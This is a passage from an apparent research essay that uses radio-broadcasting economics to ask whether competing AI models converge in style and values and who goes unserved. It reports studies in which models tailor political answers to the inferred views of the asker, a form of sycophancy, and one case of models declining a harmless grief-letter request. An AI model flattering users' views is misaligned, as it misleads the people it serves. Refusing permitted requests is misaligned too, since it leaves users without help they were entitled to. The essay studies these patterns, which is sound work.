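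Most of this work concerns repetition within one model. Qiu and colleagues offer more direct evidence of similarity between models. They compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, which is built on Llama, at matching stages of training. The distance between the two models' embeddings was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference optimization and 0.164 after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Preference optimization made the content of their answers much more alike, while their opening phrases and use of headings grew further apart. But both models come from the Allen Institute, so the cause could be overlapping preference data rather than a general tendency of raters to like the same things.

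Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced one similarity between different companies' models to training data. They asked four small models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, to write a story, and collected 20,000 results. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. The name occurred about 900 times more often than in a collection of contemporary novels.

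Overlapping pre-training data is not a simple explanation, because the 11 words were rare there too. Even in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. But that share rose from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference optimization and 10.9% in reinforcement learning, and the last two stages teach a model which answers to favor. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which filled many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keeper. If so, he resembles a common-denominator program, chosen because he offends nobody. Hamilton and Mimno did not test this explanation, and the other three companies do not publish their training data.

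The effect of training on rivals' outputs is the hardest to isolate. Rivals' models can influence training through fine-tuning examples, web pages or preference data; the Allen Institute, for example, also used GPT models to judge which answers were better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favor models related to them by training data or lineage, so a company that uses a rival's model as a judge may pass some of that model's preferences on to its own. A controlled test would train otherwise identical models on the outputs of different teacher models and measure whether each became more similar to its own teacher than to the others. Without such an experiment or access to companies' training records, researchers cannot tell how much of the overlap between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o came from training on one model's output and how much from training on the same web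 data.

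## How alike are competing AI models in their values?

Two AI models can write very differently and still lean the same way on moral and political questions. A shared lean does not necessarily leave anyone unserved, because some users agree with it and others may easily get a different answer by asking. Differences between companies' models also do not guarantee that everyone has a suitable one. The counterpart of an unserved radio audience is a group of people whose values match no model's default answers. Researchers can find such a group only by comparing models with the public, but many studies compare models only with one another.

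### Ways of measuring a model's values

The easiest way to compare models' values is to give them a survey written for people, but the results can depend on how each model handles multiple-choice questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used a test in which a model that ignored the content of the questions would score near the center, so a central score may come from moderate answers or from a model that barely considered the content. Models may also answer surveys differently from other requests. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

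Another method forces a model to choose between two values. For example, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats. The model can't fully follow the instruction and also give sound business advice. These cases reveal priorities that a survey might miss, but researchers write them to provoke conflict, so they are a poor guide to how often models disagree in ordinary use.

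Researchers also ask models to judge moral or legal cases, such as how long a police traffic stop should last. Numerical answers are easy to compare, but a brief question leaves out facts that a court would consider, and a model may just repeat a rule it has learned.

Answers to everyday requests most closely reflect normal use, but researchers often rely on another model to decide which values those answers express. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time.

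Evasive answers are a problem for all these methods. Suppose researchers score views on abortion from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). A model that refuses to take a side usually gets a 5. A model that always takes a middle position also gets a 5, and a model whose answers score 8 with liberal users and 2 with conservative users averages 5. Timoneda uses a similar example to argue that average scores hide which users get an answer and what they are told.

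### A shared lean in political surveys

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models from five companies 1,540 Pew Research Center survey questions and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of American Democrats or Republicans. All six models were closer to Democrats, on 57% to 63% of questions overall and 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. They also all scored left of center on two other political tests.

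They then repeated the 500 most partisan questions, adding a sentence about who was asking.

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models' answers shifted much further for the Republican asker than for the Democratic one, at least partly because they had less room to move left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. This suggests that their usual leftward lean comes partly from answers tailored to what an imagined researcher would like, although a model's account of what an asker wants may not explain its own answer.

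The identity experiment is strong evidence that the six models give similar answers by default but readily change them. A conservative who mentions their politics can get different answers from the same model. But the model may be flattering them instead of reasoning from their values, so the different answers don't necessarily serve them well.

### Judging what is reasonable

Law often relies on what ordinary people consider reasonable. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each, and to 500 people recruited online. About half of the people gave the ideal amount instead, so the main comparison is with the other half. On most questions, the models' typical answers fell within the normal range of human answers. The table shows the medians for some of the questions on which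 they differed.

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

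Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco see signs here of a bias toward government and corporations, but they did not design the questions to test for one. The detention figure may also come from American immigration law, which generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order.

The models' answers were more alike than people's on most questions. Nearly all gave 24 hours as reasonable notice before a landlord enters a home. At least half put the price of a demonstration permit at exactly $50, whereas people's answers were typically $75 away from the human median. A user who switched companies would usually have received the same number again. The exceptions included detention, on which the models' answers varied much more than people's.

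The models' answers also resembled those of men, white people, older people and graduates only slightly more than those of other respondents. For example, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the average similarity was 0.702 for white respondents and 0.686 for everyone else. The significance tests used thousands of simulated comparisons drawn from the same few hundred people, which makes these small gaps look more certain than they are. The results are weak evidence that the models leave any group out.

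### Where companies' models disagree

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found much more disagreement when they gave over 300,000 value conflicts to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each of the two values. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 scores on whichever value divided the models more. To select cases for closer study, they used a cutoff of 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and six score 2. More than 70,000 conflicts, roughly a quarter, produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

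Some of the differences were between companies. Anthropic's Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's expressed efficiency and professional excellence, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok expressed emotional depth. When a grieving user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, three Claude models were outliers in declining the request as too personal. That user would have had a reason to try another company's model.

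The study compares models only with one another, and a Claude model did much of the scoring. Ten of the 12 models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the patterns for Google and xAI rest on one model each. Models from the same company often disagreed. OpenAI's five models were strongly divided on more than 26,000 conflicts, even after the researchers removed similar conflicts. The same published rules applied to all five, so some differences between models are probably accidents of training that a company did not choose and might not preserve in its next version.

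Timoneda compared six companies' models in 7,500 conversations. A scripted user let an opinion slip in small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave the same firm answer to every user. On abortion they behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered and moved toward the views of whoever was asking.
- Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position with anyone.
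- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, but did not move toward their views.
- Grok 4.3 moved toward conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

All six models agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to go along with a user's opinion. Timoneda therefore treats their restraint as a policy. However, the study ran its conversations through programming interfaces or downloaded models, and companies may add instructions to their chat apps that change the results. It also did not measure which approach the public would prefer. A user who wants a direct opinion and one who wants a neutral summary might both find a suitable model among the six, and a test of average political lean would miss that variety.

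### Models sold on a political stance

Grok is the clearest case of a company trying to set its model apart politically. According to Timoneda, xAI's leaders presented it as an alternative to chatbots they considered too "woke". After a 2023 audit found that Grok also leaned left, the company promised to make it more neutral. By 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right.

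Tests provide stronger evidence that Grok differs from other models than that it is conservative. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-playing scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its underlying average could plausibly be from about −22 to +7. That range is well below the other models' averages, but it includes zero. In one of the conflicts that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested, Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, which a conservative customer would be unlikely to expect.

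Timoneda's comparison of two versions of Grok helps explain these mixed results. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, whereas Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives, though Grok's average position stayed about the same. Grok also accommodated climate skeptics more than the other models did. Fox News became distinctive by showing everyone the same conservative programs, but Grok differs from other models largely in which users it agrees with. A liberal who tried it might conclude that it was moderate, and the company could change this behavior in the next version without telling anyone.

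### People whom no default suits

The best evidence about unserved groups comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help talking to one's mother, and showed each person 20 of them, each with four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, two expressed opposite values, and the fourth balanced those values.

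Most of the requests concerned two scales from research on global values. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. For example, someone who has suffered a loss might want comfort that draws on their faith or a secular reminder that healing takes time. The second scale runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

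People varied widely on both scales within every country, and the pattern was similar across countries. By contrast, the English answers of 21 models were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. By this measure, the other 59% had preferences outside the range of the models' defaults.

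The 41% figure probably makes the mismatch look larger than it is. It leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, which people did 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, where that answer was least popular. The omission also makes individual scores unreliable. An American who saw 14 requests about the two scales and chose the default for 61% of them would have only five or six choices left, or fewer than three per scale. Scores based on so few choices would vary widely even if people picked at random, whereas each model's score averaged its answers to all the requests.

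A safer finding is that people were still evenly balanced between traditional and secular-rational answers when the researchers included the default choices, while the models' English answers were not. When a model answered the same request four times, it gave at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. The models date from early 2025 or before, and GPT-4o judged which values their answers expressed, with an accuracy of 80% to 91% on labeled examples.

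The models could give the missing answers. When the researchers asked them for four responses representing "diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. In preference optimization, people's choices can't show that some of them wanted a religious answer if every answer on offer is secular. The survey in Atlanta had a similar flaw, because it offered listeners only two formats.

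Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model toward traditional values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred answers. When the options came from 21 different models, the retrained model's answers were more traditional than the original's in 56% of comparisons, little better than chance. When the options came from one model that had been told to vary them, the figure was 81%. The researchers then used the second method to collect more than 233,000 human choices, which they published as the Community Alignment dataset.

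Using several models might help people whom no single model suits. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of American demographic groups. They found that mixtures of several models' answers fit groups' opinions much better than the best single model did, and that adding models improved the fit, although some groups remained harder to match. Suppose 60% of a group agrees with a statement, while one model agrees 90% of the time and another 30%. An equal mix of the two models would match the group. The models were tested in 2023, and the researchers calculated the best mixtures themselves. An ordinary user would have to find the right models and know how much weight to give each.

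Steiner's model of competing stations doesn't easily explain why the neglected groups are so large. In that model, with six rivals, an unserved group can be at most a seventh of the audience. People who prefer traditional answers appear to be a much larger group than that, and Republicans are too. Either something other than the pursuit of the largest audience keeps the AI models' defaults similar, or most people don't care enough about these differences to choose an AI model based on them. The popularity of the default Llama answer suggests that indifference is at least part of the explanation.

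## Do AI developers face the conditions that led broadcasters to duplicate?

Steiner's and Beebe's predictions depend on how broadcasters earned money and how people chose what to hear. The table compares early broadcasting with AI in late 2026 on the five points that matter most in their models.

| Condition | Early broadcasting | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue depends on the number of users | Yes | Only in part |
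| Few channels | Yes | No, though few companies can build the most capable models |
| High fixed costs | Yes | Yes, but each answer costs money too |
| One choice per user at a time | Yes | No for many software developers, unclear for the public |
| People accept a second choice | Disputed | Many seem to |

### Who pays for AI

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's sources of revenue as consumer subscriptions, business services, advertising and usage fees from developers who build its models into their own software. Businesses provided a growing share during 2026. Consumers provided about 60% of revenue at the start of the year, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), and about half by the autumn, according to 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026). Nearly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were paying for it.

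Advertising, the main source of money for early radio, is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), they were earning $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, though the higher rate may not last. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so advertising provided roughly 4% to 6% of it.

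An AI developer's revenue can depend little on the size of its audience. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Anthropic's Claude models in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI $10 billion. Anthropic counts some sales through partners that OpenAI leaves out, which exaggerates the gap. Even so, a radio station with a seventh of its rival's audience would rarely have earned nearly as much. Anthropic can because it sells mostly to businesses, which provide about 80% of its revenue according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

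Advertising brings OpenAI $2 billion a year, which is less than $2 per free user. Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each pay more than $100,000 a year (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Each of these customers brings in as much as showing ads to more than 50,000 free ChatGPT users.

Steiner assumed that every station tried to attract as many listeners as it could. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 to aim for revenue instead of user numbers. His memo said the company would sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay" before offering a new capability to everyone. The free version of ChatGPT will remain, but its users will have less influence over what OpenAI builds first.

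### What each kind of revenue rewards

Even the advertising in ChatGPT works differently from radio's. Radio advertisers paid for everyone who might be listening, whereas most ChatGPT campaigns now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of a conversation and to the user's past chats, and does not show them near sensitive topics such as mental health or politics. OpenAI can therefore earn ad money directly from a conversation about enchiladas but not from one about an election. This gives it little direct reason to offer the political answers most people like, though it still has a reason not to offend users who might take their shopping questions elsewhere.

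Matching advertisements to conversations can also make it profitable to serve minority tastes. A bluegrass station needs enough listeners to cover its costs, but a chatbot can show a banjo advertisement to a single user who asks about banjos. OpenAI says it will prevent very narrow targeting, which limits this advantage.

Subscriptions reward strong preferences better than advertising does. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $20 a month for a chatbot that reasons from their religious tradition. Their subscriptions would bring in $24 million a year, whereas advertising at less than $2 per person would bring in under $200,000. But people subscribe to a whole service, so someone who dislikes a chatbot's religious advice may keep paying because it is good at spreadsheets, and the company may never learn that they wanted different advice.

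When developers charge by usage, a programmer who runs AI agents all day generates far more revenue than someone who asks one painful moral question a year, however much the answer matters to that person. Developers who depend on usage fees therefore have a strong reason to make their systems better at programming and much less reason to offer variety in moral advice.

A large business customer can pay for a model that suits its unusual needs. But whoever signs the contract often isn't the one who reads the model's answers. An employer may want a model that avoids controversy even if its staff would prefer a franker one. A religious charity could pay for an assistant that shares its outlook, but the same number of believers scattered across a country have nobody to negotiate for them.

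### Fixed costs and the cost of one more taste

Developers' fixed costs are far higher than any broadcaster's were. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and related equipment, and that it cannot cancel 70% of that amount. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would take about six and a half years to cover that 70%.

But AI companies also spend money on each answer. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion, or 58% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. Some of that paid for training and research, so the share that depends on use is lower. Still, a developer loses money on a free user when advertising doesn't cover the cost of that user's answers, which weakens the incentive to seek the largest possible audience. The contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel have the opposite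 effect, because capacity it has already paid for earns nothing while idle.

Whether broadcasters or AI developers serve minority tastes depends most on the cost of serving one more group. A classical station needed its own license, transmitter and programs, but a model that gives religious answers to the people who want them can share the default model's training and run on the same chips. The added fixed cost is therefore that of adapting an existing model, which can be a tiny fraction of the cost of building one.

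### Open-weight models as extra channels

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can adapt those models. Fortier and colleagues, for example, adapted a version of Meta's Llama with very little data. If adapting a model cost $50,000 and each user brought in $5 a month more than they cost to serve, the adapted model would break even in a year with 834 users. A new model that cost $300 million would need five million users.

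AI models are not scarce in the way radio frequencies were. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found 296 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one connection. If these were 296 stations in Steiner's model, every group larger than about 0.3% of the audience would be served, provided it could cover the cost of a model.

That figure is too optimistic, partly because the 296 include old versions and close variants. Use is also very uneven. Fradkin measured how much text each model received per day, and the mean was about 27 times the median, so a few models received most of the text.

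Adapted models also keep much of the original's character, as Fortier and colleagues found when they tried to teach Llama an unfamiliar metaphor. A hundred adapted Llamas might differ from one another no more than the rock and alternative stations that shared many of their songs. An adapted model may also be less capable than the leading ones, so users would have to give up some quality to get answers that suit them. Readers of a small Chicago newspaper would have faced the same choice, because the large papers had spent so much on reporters.

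Another bottleneck is web search. To answer questions about recent events, many models look up web pages through a search engine, a step called grounding. Stucke argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* that only Google can provide grounding at sufficient scale and quality, so rival developers must rely on Google or fall behind. Google handles about 90% of searches outside China. In 13 months it gathers as much data on searches and clicks as Microsoft would in 17.5 years.

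As an example, Stucke describes asking two models about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk a few days after it happened. Google's Gemini answered in eight paragraphs and compared the killing with the assassinations of the 1960s. Meta's model gave two sentences and suggested checking the news. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one question and Stucke infers from the short answer that Meta's model lacked grounding. But if most developers did rely on Google's index, a new model would add less variety in news than a new radio station with its own reporters.

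### Do people use more than one model?

In Steiner's model, people listened to one station at a time, so a station gained each listener either from a rival or from among those who hadn't been listening. Fradkin looked for similar effects in OpenRouter's daily figures from January to April 2025, when three important models came out.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to have taken users mainly from the company's previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and then Gemini 2.5 Pro, use of both grew quickly, and use of competing models did not obviously fall. Fradkin concludes that the models differed in ways that mattered to customers, and that some releases expanded the market instead of dividing it. If so, AI developers had less reason to copy one another than Steiner's stations did.

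However, OpenRouter was growing very fast, with daily use rising from around 50 billion tokens (short pieces of text) to more than 250 billion. A model whose use stayed level was therefore losing share, even if none of its existing users left. A popular new model may also have brought customers to OpenRouter from elsewhere, and Fradkin acknowledges that the analysis assumes this did not happen.

Company results from 2026 also suggest a growing market. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, helped by new models, AI agents and price cuts that *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes as aggressive. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the same quarter, so OpenAI's growth cannot have come mainly at Anthropic's expense. When growth slows, the companies may compete more directly for the same customers.

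Fradkin also found that popular applications used a mix of models, which is called multihoming. In two programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. Users of SillyTavern, an application for chatting with invented characters, favored DeepSeek and Claude but also used many less common models. Shapes Inc, another chat application, relied mostly on cheap, fast models.

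A mix within an application does not prove that each person uses several models. If half of Cline's users chose only Claude and half only Gemini, the application would still show a mix. The study also excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to be programming or chatting with fictional characters. The study therefore shows that software developers can easily combine models, but not that ordinary users do.

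Multihoming encourages variety most when people pay by use. A developer can then earn money from a model that is best at one unusual task, even if its users rely on other models for everything else. People who pay for only one monthly subscription are more likely to choose a model that is good at everything, which gives developers a reason to make similar all-purpose products.

### Leaderboards as audience ratings

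AI developers have leaderboards, much as radio stations had audience ratings. Some leaderboards rank models by their scores on tests with right answers. If every developer aims for a higher score in mathematics, the models become more alike, but few users lose anything as a result. On other leaderboards, such as LMArena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These votes measure taste as well as accuracy, so they are closer to audience ratings.

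Leaderboards based on users' votes could push developers toward the majority harder than radio ratings pushed stations. Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 750 prefer long answers with headings, 170 prefer brief ones, and 80 like neither and vote at random. Four AI systems already write long answers. In Steiner's model, a fifth system would do better to write brief ones, because it would get all 170 users who prefer them instead of sharing the 750 with four others. On the leaderboard, it would win only 21% of its contests against the other four, because it would get the votes of those 170 people and half of the 80 who vote at random. If it wrote long answers too, it would win about half. The brief system would still win only 21% if it faced a hundred systems that wrote long answers, so a crowded market would not make the minority attractive to a developer who cares only about this kind of ranking,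 as it eventually does to a radio station.

Votes do not measure the strength of a preference either. The vote of someone who finds headings mildly pleasant counts as much as the vote of someone who finds them unbearable. Companies that train models on average user ratings have a similar problem. Separate rankings for different languages or tasks would help some groups, but only those that somebody thought to create a category for.

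These effects matter only if rankings influence customers or training. Fradkin's data suggest that customers did not simply follow test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% on a programming test and cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% and cost $1.25. Claude was still used more on OpenRouter. The comparison is not entirely fair to Gemini, which had been available for only a few weeks, at first in a free version with strict limits on use. But it suggests that a developer can keep customers without leading the rankings, perhaps because they like how a model writes or their software works well with it.

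### One company with a channel for everyone

The most important difference between a radio station and an AI model is that the model can respond differently to each user. It can follow a request for a brief answer, apply standing instructions, or draw on its memory of earlier conversations. A developer is therefore more like a single owner of many stations than like one station. In Steiner's analysis, such an owner offers variety because people who can't find their favorite program will switch off, whereas in Beebe's, the owner offers only the program that everybody will accept.

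Which version applies depends on what dissatisfied users would do. Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and 170 of them would prefer something other than the default. The table shows what the company would gain by tailoring its answers to those 170.

| What the 170 would do without tailoring | Monthly gain from tailoring |
|---|---|
| Cancel | $1,700 |
| Leave for a rival that suits them better | $1,700 |
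| Stay, but pay $14 each for answers that suit them | $680, if the company can charge them more |
| Stay, and pay no more for better answers | $0 |

Only the last row matches Beebe's single owner. The row about rivals describes competing companies, and the row about higher prices applies only where companies can charge for a better fit, which early radio could not do. AI developers often have both rivals and paying customers, so they have more reason to tailor their models than Beebe's owner had to add a station. In a related mathematical result, Collina and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, competition serves people with different aims well if companies can tailor models to each user, but may fail to do so if each company must offer everyone the same model.

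Tailoring is also much cheaper than opening a station, so even a small gain might justify it. But a company has to check that each version is safe and accurate, and it may face criticism for telling liberals and conservatives different things. Some companies may therefore keep a single cautious default, even when tailoring would please more users.

The range of answers a model can give is also limited. Zhang, Milli and colleagues got many more answers that reflected traditional values when they asked models for diverse values, but Schaeffer's team was only modestly successful at steering models away from obvious metaphors. Users can apparently change the values in a model's answers more easily than the range of ideas.

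### How many people change the default?

Radio listeners could discover other stations by turning the dial, but chatbot users have no list of the ways a model could answer. Like the Fulton County sheriff who had never heard of WGKA, a grieving user who receives secular advice may not realize that the same model could draw on their faith.

There is little public evidence on how many people change a chatbot's settings or ask for a different kind of answer. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues provides indirect evidence. Americans chose an alternative to Llama's default answer about four times in ten, and Indians did so more often. Many people therefore want something else when they can see the alternatives and choosing one takes no effort. The survey could not show how many would have asked for those alternatives themselves. If Americans asked for something different only 5% of the time,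 they would be accepting an answer they liked less than an alternative about a third of the time.

In that case, Beebe's analysis would fit most users even though the technology could support Steiner's. The default would work like a common-denominator program. Large groups could lack a suitable default because their members do not leave, and so no company gains much by serving them.

Automatic personalization could change this by removing the need to ask. OpenAI already uses past chats and saved memories to choose advertisements, if the user's settings allow it, and a company could use the same information to adjust answers. But to offer religious comfort to the right people, the company would have to guess their religion, and it could guess wrong. It could also flatter them, as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests may have done.

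### Small languages

Speakers of small languages are harder to serve by adjusting a default, because a model must first learn the language well. Developers need text in the language, people to rate the answers, and tests to check for mistakes. These costs do not shrink with the number of speakers. If bringing a language up to standard cost $2 million and 50,000 speakers each brought in an extra $20 as a result, the company would gain $1 million in revenue but lose $1 million overall, just as a classical station can lose money despite loyal listeners.

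For example, the models tested by Davey, Adelöw and colleagues handled Basque poorly, but nearly all Basque speakers also speak Spanish or French, so they can switch languages and the company keeps them as users. They are in the same position as the talk fans in Beebe's version of the radio market. A company that charges by the token may even earn more from a language its model handles badly, if the model breaks the words into more tokens.

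Unlike a local station, a worldwide AI service can combine speakers who live far apart into one audience, as Waldfogel hoped satellite radio would do for fans of Spanish-language rock. It can also reuse much of what a model has learned from larger languages. It may therefore offer a mediocre version in a language for which no local company could afford to build a model. People who speak only a small language have the most to gain from a better version, but where they are poor, companies that put revenue first will have little reason to pay for it.

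## What do economic models of competing AI systems predict?

An advertising writer who asks a chatbot for a slogan has good reason to avoid the answer it gives most often, because a competitor may have asked the same chatbot. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024; revised October 2025) starts from this observation. The competitors in its main model are people who use AI tools, not companies that build them.

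### When everyone uses the same tool

In Raghavan's model, each player uses an AI tool to produce one output. If C players produce the same type of output, each receives d/s(C), where d is the value of that type and s(C) grows with C. If s(C) equals C, the players split the value equally, just as Steiner's stations split an audience. Other versions of s(C) penalize duplication more or less heavily. In the word game Scattergories, for example, duplicate answers score nothing.

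Suppose two writers use the same chatbot, which offers one slogan worth 1 and another worth 0.6. A writer with no competitors would always use the better slogan. If both writers used it, they would split its value and get 0.5 each, and either could get 0.6 by switching, so each should vary their choice. If one writer picks the better slogan with probability p, the other gets an average of 1 − p/2 by picking it and 0.6 × (1 + p)/2 by picking the weaker one. These averages are equal when p is 0.875, and if both writers use that probability, neither can gain by changing.

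The two writers would earn more in total if they duplicated each other less. Their combined income is the total value of the slogans that at least one of them uses. If both follow the same rule and cannot coordinate, their combined income is highest when each picks the better slogan with probability 0.625. They won't do this on their own, because each ignores the income they take from the other.

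| Writers | Better slogan, competing | Better slogan, best shared rule | Total value, competing | Total value, best shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 72.5% | 56.4% | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Very many | 62.5% | 50% | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Competition therefore increases diversity, but still leaves too little of it. Raghavan proves that both results hold for any number of players and any set of values, though in some cases the difference is zero. Even so, competing players always produce at least half of the highest possible total value.

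Some of the duplication in this example is accidental, because the writers choose at the same time, whereas Steiner's stations could see what was already on the air. If the second writer could see the first one's choice, they would take the slogan worth 0.6 instead of half of the slogan worth 1, and the total would be 1.6. But if the weaker slogan were worth only 0.4, both writers would always use the better one, even if they could see each other's choices, because half of its value would still be more than 0.4. A second station plays country for the same reason.

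### Why this does not contradict Steiner

Steiner is famous for arguing that competing stations duplicate one another, while Raghavan concludes that competition encourages variety. They are making different comparisons. Raghavan compares more rivals with fewer, and Steiner's model gives the same result for that comparison, since adding stations eventually brought talk and classical music to the town of 1,000 listeners. Steiner's conclusion comes from comparing rivals with a single owner. An agency that employed both writers would care about their combined income, so it would have them use the better slogan less often than they would as rivals.

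Both models can also assume that people have no second choice. In one of Raghavan's interpretations, d is the share of consumers who want a particular type of output and will accept no other. If customers who wanted the second slogan would accept the first, the agency would gain nothing by supplying both. Beebe made the same argument about a single owner of several stations.

### Word games and app icons

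To test the theory, Raghavan had six small downloadable models play Scattergories, in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. The experiment used 25 combinations of letter and category, and a seventh model judged whether the answers were valid. Each simulated player chose how random the model's answers should be. In the main version, players who gave the same valid answer split the point.

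With only one player, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. With enough players, though, those using Phi earned more. Llama's first answer was usually right, but when players made its output more random, much of the added variety was wrong. Phi could produce a wider range of correct answers. When players could choose between the two models, most of those in larger groups chose Phi, even though an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked Llama higher.

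Players also chose more randomness as their number grew, though less than would have been best for the group. When Llama 3.1 competed with the smaller Llama 3.2, a few players chose Llama 3.2, although it did worse at every level of competition. The experiment somewhat overstates variety, because it counts "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers.

A second experiment used 30 app icons and four image models. A simulated customer wanted an image like the real icon but gave the players only a written description of it. Each player chose a model, and whoever produced the closest image won the customer. CogView4's images were closest to the real icons on average, with a distance of 0.413, followed by FLUX.1-dev (0.428), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.442) and PixArt-Sigma (0.462). CogView4 did not take the whole market, because the other models sometimes came closer. As the number of players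 rose to 20, they spread more evenly across the models and their images became less alike.

Critics often fault Steiner's model for relying on rigid types. This experiment is a useful check because its images almost never match exactly, so its results do not depend on sorting outputs into such types. But the players could choose only which AI model to use, while real designers can also edit an image or generate ten and choose one.

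### Changing the prompt or changing the tool

If users could get different answers by rewording a request, they would have little need for different models. Raghavan tested the effect of rewording with 11 prompts for Scattergories, some of which asked for creative answers that nobody else would think of. Each of the six models answered every prompt at three levels of randomness, which gave 33 sets of answers per model. Raghavan then measured how differently any two sets ranked the possible answers. A standard sorting program, set to form six groups, put each model's 33 sets in a separate group.

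Switching models therefore changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did, which agrees with Schaeffer's results for metaphors. Different models' answers may still have had much in common, since the sorting program could separate them even if they shared many favorites. The two Llama models were also noticeably closer to each other than other pairs were. The prompts contained no personal details or long lists of examples, which might change a model's preferences more than rewording does.

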